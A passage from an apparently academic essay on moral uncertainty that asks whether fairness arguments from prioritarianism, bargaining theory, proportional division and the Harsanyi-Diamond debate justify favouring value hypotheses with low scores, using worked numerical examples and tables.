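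Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, doesn't share the intuition. Porter finds it natural to save the young adult from the risk of a life mostly spent in bed, even if she slightly prefers otherwise. Otsuka and Voorhoeve cite a study to show that people judge alike for themselves and for a single stranger, but Porter points out that its subjects rated how bad various conditions were and did not say which treatment a stranger should give.

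Porter also thinks Otsuka and Voorhoeve have misnamed the fault. A case with only one person has no separate persons to ignore, so the charge must be that prioritarians neglect the unity of the individual. Having a justification available also doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. Suppose Emma deserves ten years in prison for a killing, and a judge could instead give her an even chance of fifteen years or immediate freedom. The judge could tell her the gamble was for her own sake, but a believer in retribution would still refuse it. Porter anticipates the objection that punishment doesn't aim at Emma's good, and replies that a follower of Hegel, who thinks punishment honours the criminal, would refuse the gamble as well. A prioritarian who thinks justice should protect people from bad lives can refuse the stranger's gamble on similar grounds.

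Parfit replies by considering Tom alone, with an even chance of being at 10 or at 80. Each act would do for Tom exactly what it did when Ted existed. If Tom is at 10 and the chooser has bet on his being at 80, his complaint seems no better when Ted exists than when he doesn't. This is persuasive if a complaint depends only on what happens to the person making it. But on the competing claims view, it also matters who would have got the benefit instead.

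Another of Parfit's examples is less open to disagreement. In one hell, fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony. In another, a billion people each suffer a minute of it, which adds up to slightly more agony in total. The first hell is clearly worse. Since neither contains any inequality, how badly off each person is in absolute terms seems to matter apart from any comparison with others.

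Parfit also tries to account for the shift between one person and two. Jack, who is 40 and ill, can have a treatment that ensures he lives to 70, or one that gives him an even chance of living to 60 or 90, for an expected lifespan of 75. If the possible gain went to Jill instead, Jack would face only the possible loss, and his expected lifespan would be 65. A prioritarian who gives weight to expected levels as well as final ones therefore has a stronger reason to protect Jack in the second case. She can accept the shift without making Jack's claim depend on how he compares with Jill.

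The dispute remains open, but neither side offers a reason of fairness to apply rank weights to one person's futures, favouring the lowest because it is the lowest. On Otsuka and Voorhoeve's view, the extra weight disappears when only one person's futures are at stake. Their critics keep it, but make it depend on how badly off the person would be in a future, not on where that future ranks.

### From badly off people to low scores

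The critics' view might support some extra weight for low scores across hypotheses, but only by transforming the scores, as the square roots do, instead of sorting them. Even that is difficult to support, because the uncertainty in Parfit's example is about how Tom fares, whereas everybody may fare the same whichever value hypothesis is true.

Suppose that option A preserves a remote wetland that nobody will visit. Wild nature has great value under hypothesis 1, some under hypothesis 2 and none under hypothesis 3, so A scores 9, 6 and 0. The wetland and every person are in the same condition in all three cases. A score of 0 means that preserving the wetland achieves nothing of value, not that anyone is badly off. The Priority View is a view about favouring people at low levels, so it doesn't apply to an option's low score.

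A prioritarian might reply that value itself has diminishing importance, but that would be a new principle, and it would fit poorly with the original principle of giving priority to the badly off. If hypothesis 3 is prioritarian, its scores already give more weight to benefits for the badly off. Applying diminishing importance to those scores would discount the same benefits a second time, for a reason unrelated to who receives them.

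Prioritarianism can still apply across hypotheses when they are about what makes a life go well. Suppose Tom has many achievements and little pleasure. His wellbeing is 20 if only pleasure matters and 80 if only achievement matters. An agent could give him either a pleasure worth 10 on the first theory and nothing on the second, or an achievement worth 11 on the second and nothing on the first. With equal credences, a prioritarian can favour the pleasure, because Tom really is badly off if pleasure is what matters. This reasoning requires the two theories to share a scale. It also gives extra weight to the pleasure because of Tom's level of wellbeing, so it provides no general reason to favour whichever hypothesis scores an option lowest.

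### The premises applied to hypotheses

The nearest human parallel to a set of value hypotheses is a set of possible people of whom only one will ever exist. In a case from Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey's 2016 article, either Ann or Bob will come into existence, with an even chance of each. The chooser can guarantee a well-being of 60 for whoever exists, or can choose an option that gives 40 if it is Ann and 80 if it is Bob. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey think it is clear that she should choose the 60, even though only one person will exist and so there will be no inequality. If fairness explains why she should, then fairness might not require several actual subjects.

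Philosophers disagree about what does explain it. Parfit doesn't count people who never exist among the badly off. Otsuka grants claims to anyone who has a chance of existing, weighted partly by how likely they are to exist. In *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could*, O'Brien (2026) revisits a case of this kind, which prioritarians can explain but egalitarians seemingly cannot. In *Priority, Not Equality, for Possible People*, Nebel (2017) holds that only inequalities between actual people are objectionable, so it is not unfair to Ann that Bob would have been better off.

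Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey's own solution gives each person a score that combines her final well-being with the well-being she could expect if she existed, with each extra unit of expected well-being adding less than the one before. Nebel shows that this can favor an option that is worse whatever happens. In his example, a patient will have one child, either Cat (probability 0.55), with a well-being of 1, or Dan (probability 0.45), with a well-being of 81. Her doctor could intervene so that Cat is born in either case, with a well-being of 0 in the first and 80 in the second. The resulting life would be one unit worse in both cases, but Cat's prospects would be much better. If the expected part is measured by its square root, the intervention scores 42 and not intervening scores 41.6. Positive rank weights over hypotheses never favor an option that is worse under every hypothesis, because they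 satisfy the efficiency condition. The example does make it risky to base a theory of fairness on comparisons with people who never exist.

Even if we accept such comparisons, Ann still has a claim. If the chooser gambles and Ann is born, she lives at 40 when she could have lived at 60. If an agent preserves the wetland and hypothesis 3 is true, nobody is in Ann's position, because the hypothesis has no welfare of its own.

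The premise about stakes fails for the same reason. People, and perhaps animals, have a stake in what the agent does, and a hypothesis describes how much that stake is worth. Someone who believes a hypothesis may be disappointed when the agent goes against it, but this doesn't give the hypothesis itself a stake. Some philosophers imagine representatives who bargain on behalf of each hypothesis, but we would need a separate argument to show that such representatives have claims of their own.

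The case for conflict is stronger. Option A is better under hypotheses 1 and 2, option B is better under hypothesis 3, and the agent cannot choose both. Rowe says that claims compete when a chooser cannot satisfy them all, and recommendations can compete in this way. But this conflict ends once the agent learns which hypothesis is true, whereas a doctor who learns everything about her patients still has to choose between them.

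Otsuka's point about knowledge distinguishes the two cases more sharply. The chooser who helps the man at level 10 would have done the same whatever she had learnt about Tom and Ted, but an agent that chooses B would have chosen A if it had learnt that hypothesis 1 was true, or that hypothesis 2 was. It gives those two hypotheses a combined credence of 2/3. The argument that justifies helping the worse-off person against everyone's expected interests therefore does not support B.

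Disadvantage is also missing, because nobody enjoys the higher value that A would have had under another hypothesis. The hypotheses have conflicting recommendations, but they lack the subjects, stakes and disadvantage that the fairness argument also needs.

### How far the one-person case is a model

An agent facing several value hypotheses is in this respect more like the young adult's stranger than the doctor at the clinic, because nobody else gains when its bet goes badly. When A results in the same people's lives under every hypothesis, the agent can also offer those people a justification similar to the stranger's, that it gambled on how much their lives would be worth and did not benefit another group at their expense.

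The likeness breaks down when hypotheses disagree about who counts. Suppose A is a dam that would help a town and kill the fish in a river, and only hypothesis 3 gives fish moral standing. If hypothesis 3 is true, the fish are real claimants, and the gamble can't be justified as being for their sake, because the town stood to gain while they stood to lose. Fairness may well require giving the fish's claim extra weight against the town's, but hypothesis 3 can include that weight in its own score for the dam. Rank weights would give that score extra weight merely because it is the lowest, and would do the same in the wetland case, where no such claimant exists.

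Rival hypotheses also differ from one person's prospects in that they may lack a common scale for weighing gains against losses. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey can say that Albert's chance of full sight outweighs his risk of worse sight because both are possible conditions of one boy, whose interests settle how much each matters. Their 2016 article says explicitly, as Rowe does, that a prospect has higher expected well-being for a person exactly when someone thinking rationally and only about her interests would prefer it for her sake. With rival hypotheses, there is no one person whose interests could settle how many units under hypothesis 1 make up for one under hypothesis 3. Unless something else provides a common scale, the agent can't identify the lowest score, but it also can't say that the possible gain outweighs the possible loss.

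A measure like this also explains much of the appeal of expected utility in the one-person case. The numbers come from the person's preferences over risky prospects, so they already include any caution that is reasonable on her behalf. A stranger who gives extra weight to her worse future is overriding her interests as the numbers represent them. The scores that value hypotheses assign need not come from such preferences. A hypothesis may specify how good each result is without specifying how to gamble between its own truth and the truth of its rivals. So even with a common scale, the one-person case does not establish that an agent should take the plain average. With only one person involved, nobody's complaint against another can justify extra weight, but it remains open whether the agent may be cautious about value itself.

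## Treating hypotheses as parties with claims

A value hypothesis has no welfare, but an agent can reason as if somebody represented it. Several philosophers have built decision rules on this idea. They model the uncertain agent as a group in which each member represents one hypothesis and prefers whatever that hypothesis ranks higher. A representative's influence increases with the agent's credence in the hypothesis. This is the most serious attempt to supply the separate subjects that the fairness argument lacked. The rules have attractions, but fairness to the representatives is not obviously one of them.

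### Bargaining over gains

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, adapt a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining between people. Their rule has four steps:

1. Score every option under every hypothesis. Lotteries between options also count as options, and a lottery's score is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
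2. Choose a disagreement point d, which stands for what would happen if the representatives failed to agree, and score it too.
3. Subtract the score of d from each option's score to find the option's gain under each hypothesis. Drop any option that has a negative gain under some hypothesis.
4. Raise each gain to the power of the credence in its hypothesis and multiply the results. The option with the largest product wins.

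With dᵢ for the score of d under hypothesis i, the rule maximises:

(v₁(x) − d₁)^c₁ × (v₂(x) − d₂)^c₂ × … × (vₙ(x) − dₙ)^cₙ

Using credences as exponents avoids the splitting problem that affects rank weights. If the agent splits a hypothesis with a credence of 1/3 into two identical ones with 1/6 each, the product is unchanged, because the same gain appears twice, raised to the power 1/6 each time.

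The hypotheses are not really negotiating, so nothing in the agent's situation determines the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several candidates, including the lowest available score under each hypothesis, the result of doing nothing, and a lottery that selects the option that is best under each hypothesis with probability equal to the agent's credence in that hypothesis.

The choice of disagreement point can change which lottery is best. In the earlier table, option A scored 9, 6 and 0 and option B scored 4 under every hypothesis, with a credence of 1/3 in each hypothesis. The lowest available scores are 4, 4 and 0. If these are the disagreement point, a lottery that gives A probability q has gains of 5q, 2q and 4(1 − q). The product of these gains is largest when q is 2/3, the combined credence in the two hypotheses that favour A. If the disagreement point is instead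 inaction, which is worth 0 under every hypothesis, the best lottery gives A a probability of only about 0.27.

### Evenness without ranks

Ranking options by the product of the hypotheses' gains favours even gains. With two equally credible hypotheses, gains of 4 and 4 multiply to 16, while gains of 2 and 6 multiply to 12, although both pairs add up to 8. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) count this preference for even gains as an attraction.

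This resembles the effect of rank weights, but the rule doesn't rank the gains. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out, maximising the product is equivalent to maximising the expected logarithm of the gain. So the more an option has already gained under a hypothesis, the less each further unit under that hypothesis counts, whatever the option gains under the others.

A change of units can reverse the Gini ranking but not the product ranking. Suppose we measure the second hypothesis in units a tenth of the size, so that its 4 becomes 40 and its 6 becomes 60. The product still favours the first option, by 160 to 120. Gini weights of 3/4 and 1/4 favoured the first option before the change, by 4 to 3, but now favour the second, by 16.5 to 13. The option with the higher product now has gains of 4 and 40, which are far from equal. The product favours evenness only in the sense that it compares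 proportional changes, so a rise of half under one hypothesis can make up for a fall of a third under another.

The conditions Nash used to derive the product show where this comes from. Kaczmarek and colleagues list four: changing a party's units must not change the solution; no available alternative may be better for one party and at least as good for the rest; parties in identical positions must fare equally well; and removing an option that would not have won must not change the solution.

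Only the condition about identical positions resembles fairness, and it does not require multiplication. A rule that added the gains and broke ties in favour of the more even option would satisfy that condition, as well as the second and fourth. The condition about units rules out adding, so the case for the product rests on the lack of a common scale. This reason for multiplying does not apply to an agent with a common scale. Without such a scale, an agent cannot use rank weights, because it cannot tell which score is lowest.

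### Low credence and high stakes

Bargaining also limits the influence of unlikely hypotheses with enormous stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects feel nothing. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any one time, so if she maximises expected value she may have to devote nearly all her time and money to them. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Multiplying every score under one hypothesis by a million can change which option has the highest expected value, but never which has the largest product.

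A bad enough disagreement point can undo this protection. Suppose Heiyau has a credence of 0.99 that insects do not matter. Under this hypothesis, helping people scores 1, helping insects scores 0 and disagreement scores −1,000. Under the other hypothesis, helping insects scores 1, while helping people and disagreement both score 0. The product is then largest if Heiyau spends everything on insects, because under the more likely hypothesis both options improve so much on disagreement that the difference between them hardly affects the product.

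The limit on high stakes is appealing in Heiyau's case because it keeps her from giving her life to a project she thinks almost certainly worthless, although it could also be described as fairness, since it stops one hypothesis from overriding the rest. She could get similar protection without imagining any representatives, by rescaling the scores so that each hypothesis has the same spread across her options and then averaging them, weighted by credence. This is a version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, which is philosophers' name for the expected-value rule applied to moral theories.

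Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use that version as their main standard of comparison. In 2019 they tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, partly because of how bargaining handles splitting. When scores rise in proportion to spending, the product ranks a donor's split between two charities no higher than a suitably weighted coin toss for the whole sum. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a coin.

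They also found that the bargaining rule's answer depends on how many decisions the agent considers at once. In one example, Jenny is equally torn between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. Under utilitarianism, killing the one is slightly better and funding extinction work is far better. Under common-sense morality, killing is far worse and helping the homeless is slightly better. If Jenny takes the decisions separately, under the bargaining rule she should toss a coin for each. If she takes them together, she should let two die and fund extinction work, which is nearly the best combination under both theories.

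Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the options should be the plans an agent can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both matters together, but nobody can decide on a complete plan for the rest of their life. In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) call it an open question whether bargaining or the rescaled average is superior.

### Dividing a donor's money

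Fairness fits more naturally with rules that give each hypothesis a share of the agent's resources. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd imagines an investment banker who plans to donate most of her earnings. She has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours fighting climate change for the sake of future generations. Lloyd thinks the banker should divide the money 60 to 40. Kaczmarek and colleagues share this intuition about a similar donor, and note that some philanthropists appear to distribute billions of dollars this way.

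Maximising expected value rarely gives this result. Suppose that under each theory a dollar does five times as much good at the favoured charity as at the other. If J gives h per cent of her money to global health, her donations score 100 + 4h under the health theory and 500 − 4h under the climate theory. The expected value is 260 + 0.8h, so she should give everything to global health, which yields 340, compared with 308 for the proportional split.

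In Lloyd's model, the health representative owns 60% of the money and the climate representative 40%. They may spend it as they like or make contracts. J's representatives have nothing to trade, so each spends its own share.

Rank weights do not produce this split either. The table shows J's choice under four rules, before and after every score under the climate theory doubles.

| Rule | Share to global health | Share after the climate scores double |
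|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 100% | 0% |
| Gini weights | 50% | 75% |
| Risk-weighted rule, r(p) = p² | 50% | 75% |
| Proportional division | 60% | 60% |

Both rules that use ranks choose the split at which the two scores are equal. When the climate scores double, J equalizes the scores by giving less money to climate charities, although more is at stake there. Doubling a theory's scores makes nobody better off, so J doesn't have the reason a doctor might have for giving less help to a patient who has recovered.

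Trading is useful when separate spending would be wasteful. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor, Jane, who is equally torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anybody is wrong. Funding a fertility programme scores 10 under the first and −10 under the second, and funding contraception does the reverse. If a representative of each theory spends half the money on its preferred option, the effects cancel, leaving a score of 0 under both theories. Malaria nets would score 3 under both, so the representatives agree to buy nets. If the two theories share this scale, buying nets also maximises expected value. The trade can be justified without appealing to fairness, because it is better than separate spending whichever theory is true.

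When several agreements would improve on separate spending, Lloyd tentatively chooses between them with a rule called Position Maximin. Each agreement gets a score for each representative, equal to the fraction of eligible agreements, counting itself, that the representative finds no better. The rule selects the agreement whose lowest score is highest. Suppose three representatives rank three agreements, best first, as X-Y-Z, Z-Y-X and Y-X-Z. X and Z each come last for at least one representative, so each has a lowest score of 1/3. Y never ranks below second, so its lowest score is 2/3 and it wins.

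This rule is closer to rank weights than the Nash product is, since it gives all the weight to the lowest position. But it compares places in orderings, not amounts of value. Lloyd adopts it because some moral theories do not evaluate gambles by expected value, and Nash's solution cannot handle those theories. That reason does not depend on the lowest-placed representative being owed anything.

### Whether the shares are owed

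Lloyd does describe each representative's share in the initial division as fair. But the share is proportional to J's credence, and it is hard to see why credence should create an entitlement. A person's share of a common fund does not normally shrink because somebody doubts her opinions. Without a separate argument for the entitlement, calling the shares fair mostly restates the intuition that J should divide her money 60 to 40.

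That intuition might also be a habit. Lloyd describes investors who spread their savings evenly over whatever funds a provider offers. They put four-fifths of their money in bonds when offered four bond funds and one share fund, and four-fifths in shares when the numbers are reversed. Lloyd replies that the intuition about J survives reflection much better than the investors' habit does.

Bargaining can also depart from fair shares. With the lowest available scores as the disagreement point, Nash's solution gives J the same 60 to 40 split. In another of Lloyd's examples, the health theory is averse to risk, and disagreement would lead to a lottery for all the money. The health representative accepts less to avoid the lottery, so global health gets only half. Negotiators who fear a breakdown often get worse deals, but few people would say their fear makes the result fair.

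Lloyd's treatment of contracts is difficult to combine with the idea that moral theories have claims. Suppose one theory's representative gives way on today's spending in return for getting its way on tomorrow's. If J then loses confidence in that theory, Lloyd thinks the representative's contractual rights should shrink, because J's past credences should not govern her now. Lloyd also holds that if J fails to carry out the first half of such a deal, the second half still stands, so the side that got nothing today must still give way tomorrow. People treated like this would have serious complaints, but Lloyd's position is reasonable for moral theories because no one is cheated.

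Choices that J cannot divide raise the same difficulty. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider someone with a 10% credence that she should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others. One version of their theory gives each representative a lottery ticket, so there is a 10% chance that she pushes him. One of the three finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. In the alternative version, she does whatever would have been most likely to win, so the 10% representative loses its chance and gets no compensation. They argue for this version on the grounds that a theory of moral uncertainty should recommend a definite action.

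### A parliament of delegates

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give theories votes instead of property. Each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote believing that an option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to compromise. Newberry and Ord present this as a protection against the tyranny of the majority. In their main example, Kira's parliament would probably have her order lentil curry because no delegate would strongly object to it, even though the theories that permit it have a combined credence of only 30%.

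The delegates vote believing that a lottery will follow, but the option with the most votes wins outright. Newberry and Ord note that members of a real parliament would see through this deception, whereas we can stipulate that the imaginary delegates do not. The deception is an acceptable way to find compromises because the delegates do not exist and so nobody is deceived. If they had claims, deceiving them would be objectionable however well it worked.

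### Possible selves as stakeholders

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant makes the most direct appeal to fairness across possibilities. *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority* (2022) begins with someone who closes their eyes and tosses a coin. This person then has two potential versions, one facing heads and one facing tails, and Garrabrant calls both stakeholders in the decisions the person makes before looking.

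In *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) uses the title phrase for techniques that tend to maximise a geometric average. To calculate this average, we raise each possible value to the power of its probability and multiply the results. These techniques include Nash bargaining and Kelly betting. Kelly betting sets the size of a bet to maximise the expected logarithm of the bettor's wealth.

Once the person looks, though, only one of the two versions is actual, so the case is closer to the young adult with two possible futures than to two patients. The usual argument for Kelly betting relies on wealth compounding over many bets, where good and bad luck tend to even out, and doesn't mention stakeholders. Lloyd points out that luck doesn't even out this way with moral theories, because a theory that is right about one choice is right about every other choice of exactly the same kind.

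A geometric average can also give an unlikely hypothesis a veto. If we apply it directly to the scores in the original table, B gets 4 and A gets 0, because A scores 0 under hypothesis 3. A would still get 0 if the credence in hypothesis 3 were one in a million.

### Geometric UDT

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) applies the product of gains to a machine that has to learn what people value. The machine uses updateless decision theory (UDT), so it chooses the policy that looks best by its initial probabilities and keeps to it whatever it later observes. In Demski's example, people value either rainbows or puppies, with an even chance of each, and the machine can quickly find out which. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies.

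The best policy depends on whether each hypothesis also assigns value to what happens in the possible world where the other is true. Demski calls hypotheses that do this "nosy neighbours".

| Policy | Expected value, ordinary hypotheses | Expected value, nosy hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |

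With nosy hypotheses, the machine always makes rainbows, even after learning that people value puppies. To fix this, Demski proposes treating the choice as a bargain between the hypotheses. The disagreement point is what the machine would do if it updated on its evidence, and the machine maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that point.

In the example, the disagreement point is ordinary updating, which gives people what they turn out to value. The guarantee that no hypothesis does worse than this rules out the all-rainbow policy. A preference for even gains plays no part, because any policy that produces more rainbows across the two worlds produces fewer puppies, so there are no gains to share.

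A commenter on the post raised two problems with the product but thought both could easily be assumed away. First, if a policy is worse than the disagreement point under two hypotheses, the negative gains multiply to a positive number, so the policy can be chosen. Restricting the choice to policies with no negative gains solves this. Second, the commenter worried that Demski's use of probabilities as exponents gives unlikely hypotheses more weight when the values are below 1. This does not affect the choice, since changing the units multiplies every policy's product by the same factor.

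A more serious problem arises when two hypotheses are exact opposites. Whatever improves on the disagreement point under one is worse under the other, so the gain under each must be zero. The product is then zero, and the rule does not favour even a policy that would be better under every other hypothesis. Demski accepts this and adds that machine learning will often produce sets of hypotheses that contain such pairs. Among people, it would be strange to call a rule fair if two neighbours' opposition to each other could remove its reason to help everyone else.

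Another reply rejected the motivation altogether, on the grounds that if both hypotheses really are nosy, there is no point in finding out which is true, and the machine should make rainbows because they take fewer resources. Its author suspected that people have the contrary intuition because they want the machine to follow a good process for settling what they value.

Demski replies that this would be right if people's preferences were truly half for rainbows and half for puppies. But if people have definite values that nobody has yet identified, the all-rainbow policy risks an avoidable catastrophe for those who turn out to value puppies. Demski wants a guarantee that holds whatever the true values are, even if it lowers expected value. This guarantee would benefit the people rather than the puppy hypothesis. Demski mentions that one could also defend the guarantee by treating the probabilities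 of the hypotheses as unknown, but does not rely on that argument.

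## The Harsanyi-Diamond debate applied to hypotheses

Several of the bargaining rules can end in a lottery, and tossing a coin between two equally credible hypotheses can seem fairer than acting on one of them. Many people feel the same about tossing a coin between two patients who need the same treatment. In welfare economics, that feeling became a leading objection to John Harsanyi's argument for adding up people's expected utilities. The debate that followed helps test whether fairness applies to a coin toss between hypotheses.

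### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved a result that economists call the social aggregation theorem. It concerns prospects, which assign probabilities to possible outcomes, and it connects what is better for each person with what is better overall. It has three premises:

1. Individual rationality: each person's ranking of prospects satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. Outcomes can then have numbers, called utilities, such that a prospect is better for her exactly when its expected utility is higher.
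2. Social rationality: the overall ranking of prospects satisfies the same axioms.
3. Ex ante Pareto: if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, write the conclusion as a weighted sum. For every prospect p, overall value is

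W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b

where Uᵢ(p) is person i's expected utility, the weights aᵢ are positive and b is a constant.

The proof is less mysterious than it looks. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain it with fruit. Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries. In one prospect, a coin toss decides whether both of them get their favourite or neither does. In another, it decides which one of them does. Each person has the same half chance of the same fruit in both prospects, so by ex ante Pareto the prospects are equally good overall. By social rationality, the value of a prospect is the average value of its outcomes, so

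½W(both) + ½W(neither) = ½W(only Ann) + ½W(only Bob)

If we set the value of "neither" at zero, this becomes W(both) = W(only Ann) + W(only Bob). Benefits to different people are added together, so the utility of whoever has less gets no extra weight.

The theorem does not make the weights equal. If all of Ann's utilities are doubled, her ranking of prospects stays the same and her weight halves to compensate. The economist Amartya Sen also doubted that utilities derived from a person's ranking of prospects measure her welfare. If they don't, adding them up would not amount to utilitarianism.

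### Diamond's coin toss

In *Fairness and risk attitudes*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) describe two patients who need the same kidney, would benefit from it equally and have waited equally long. The hospital could give it to one of them outright or toss a fair coin. Exactly one patient gets the kidney either way, so Harsanyi's sum of utilities, with equal weights, is the same. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) used an example with this structure to argue that the coin toss is better, because it gives the other person a "fair shake".

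Diamond rejected the second premise, concluding that expected utility theory should not govern the overall ranking. But the same problem arises for any rule that satisfies state dominance, the condition that one prospect is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state of the world. If the coin lands heads, Ann gets the kidney, as she would have without the toss, and if it lands tails, Bob gets it, which is just as good. By state dominance, the toss is no better than giving Ann the kidney. Buchak's risk-weighted rule also satisfies state dominance, and Bradley and Stefánsson point out that nobody can apply it to social prospects and still prefer the toss.

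Harsanyi replied that a social observer should meet the same standards of rationality as anyone else. Sen answered that this assumes the point in dispute, since the example was meant to show what those standards are. Harsanyi also argued that chance had already decided, in a "great lottery of life", who would be Ann and who would be Bob. That reply is unlikely to satisfy Bob, since the hospital could still flip a coin.

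Another response is to describe the outcomes more fully. The philosopher John Broome holds that losing after a fair lottery is a different outcome from losing without one. On this description, the coin toss has better outcomes in both states, so preferring it no longer violates state dominance. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, requires the numbers to include everything that matters. If outcomes of 4 for Ann and 0 for Bob are better after a lottery than without one, the figures 4 and 0 are incomplete.

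### Two kinds of egalitarian

Egalitarians also disagree about Diamond's example. An ex ante egalitarian applies an inequality-averse rule, such as Gini weights, to each person's expected utility, and so prefers the coin toss because it gives Ann and Bob equal prospects. An ex post egalitarian applies the rule to the final distribution in each state and then averages over the states, and so is indifferent to the toss because either way one of them ends up with the kidney and the other without it.

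Changing the order of the two steps can also reverse a choice. *Unequal uncertainties and uncertain inequalities* (Gajdos and Maurin, 2004) gives an example in which workers in two sectors of equal size earn $1,000 a month. If the government allows foreign trade, wages in the first sector stay the same, while those in the second become $1,500 after a good shock and $600 after a bad one. Suppose the two shocks are equally likely, and the lower wage gets a weight of 3/4 and the higher wage 1/4. Ex ante, the expected wages under trade are $1,000 and $1,050, so trade scores 1,012.5 and is better than no trade, which scores 1,000. Ex post, trade scores 1,125 after a good shock and 700 after a bad one, an average of 912.5, so it is worse than no trade.

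Ex ante egalitarianism violates state dominance, which Fleurbaey illustrates with two regions that are both at level 5. A change in the climate will put one at 11 and the other at 0, with an equal chance of each region gaining. Each region's expected level rises to 5.5, so the ex ante rule favors the change. But with a weight of 3/4 on the worse-off region and 1/4 on the better-off one, either final distribution scores only 2.75 by the same rule, compared with 5 for no change. The rule therefore recommends a change that is certain to turn out worse by its own standard. Fleurbaey argues that following such a rule means ignoring free advice, because a friend who knew which region would gain, and who judged final distributions exactly as the chooser does, would advise against the change in either case.

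Ex post egalitarianism satisfies state dominance but violates ex ante Pareto. Mongin and Pivato give an example in which a coin toss decides who gets which of two amounts. The amounts are 9 and 81 under the first policy and 25 and 64 under the second. Each person expects 45 from the first and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer the first. With the same weights as before, the final distributions score 27 and 34.75, so the ex post rule ranks the second policy higher, contrary to both people's preferences.

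Some ex post rules override unanimous preferences even when no inequality can arise. Suppose everyone will get 100 or everyone will get 0, with even odds, and the alternative is 40 for everyone. A rule that adds up square roots chooses the 40, even though the gamble gives each person an expected 50 and everyone will end up equal. Fleurbaey fixes this by replacing each final distribution with the equal level that would be just as good, and then averaging those levels. The gamble is then worth 50. Rules with Gini weights already avoid the problem, because they score an equal distribution at its own level. But even Fleurbaey's rule overrides unanimous preferences when inequality is certain, as in the example with 9 and 81.

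Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, describe the dilemma as a choice between irrationality and paternalism. They defend the paternalism with an argument that resembles Otsuka's point about knowledge. In cases like Diamond's, the observer already knows that some people will lose, although those people do not yet know that they will be the losers.

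### Three policies for two people

Gilboa, Ben-Porath and Schmeidler argue in *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* that an adequate rule must consider both kinds of inequality together. Gajdos and Maurin restate their argument using three policies that affect two people, here called Ann and Bob, in two equally likely states, s and t.

| Policy | State s: Ann, Bob | State t: Ann, Bob | Ann's expected level | Bob's expected level |
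|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| P2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| P3 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |

Many people rank P1 above P2 and P2 above P3. P2 is better than P3 for Diamond's reason, that Bob gets a chance. P1 gives both people the same chances as P2 but never leaves one with less than the other. Chew and Sagi (2012), in *An inequality measure for stochastic allocations*, present a measure that can accommodate both a preference they call "shared destiny" and a taste for lotteries.

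Not everyone accepts this ranking, because P1 has an even chance of leaving both people with nothing, and some would give something up to avoid a general catastrophe. Fleurbaey suspects that this worry is appealing because of cases where a disaster for one generation would threaten the next.

Neither of the simple egalitarian rules produces the whole ranking. With weights of 3/4 and 1/4, the scores are:

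| Policy | Ex ante | Ex post | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| P3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last column is the kind of compromise that Gilboa and colleagues recommend. Gajdos and Maurin show that, under a few conditions on the ranking, any acceptable score must lie strictly between the ex ante and ex post scores whenever those differ. Fleurbaey and colleagues object that compromises typically have the faults of both approaches, violating ex ante Pareto as well as dominance.

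Harsanyi's premises rule out the two strict preferences one at a time. P1 and P2 have the same form as the two prospects in the fruit example, so ex ante Pareto implies that they are equally good. If it doesn't matter which of the two people gets the 1, state dominance implies that P2 and P3 are equally good.

### The same policies for two hypotheses

Now let the two people be two value hypotheses. A foundation can restore a wetland, a fresco, both or neither. Under hypothesis 1 only wild nature has value, and restoring the wetland is worth 1. Under hypothesis 2 only art has value, and restoring the fresco is worth 1. The foundation's evidence supports a credence of 1/2 in each hypothesis, and a fair coin determines the state.

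P3 restores the wetland in both states. P2 restores the wetland in state s and the fresco in state t. P1 restores neither in state s and both in state t. The four combinations of hypothesis and state are equally likely.

| Policy | Hypothesis 1, state s | Hypothesis 1, state t | Hypothesis 2, state s | Hypothesis 2, state t | Chance that the true value is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
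| P2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| P3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
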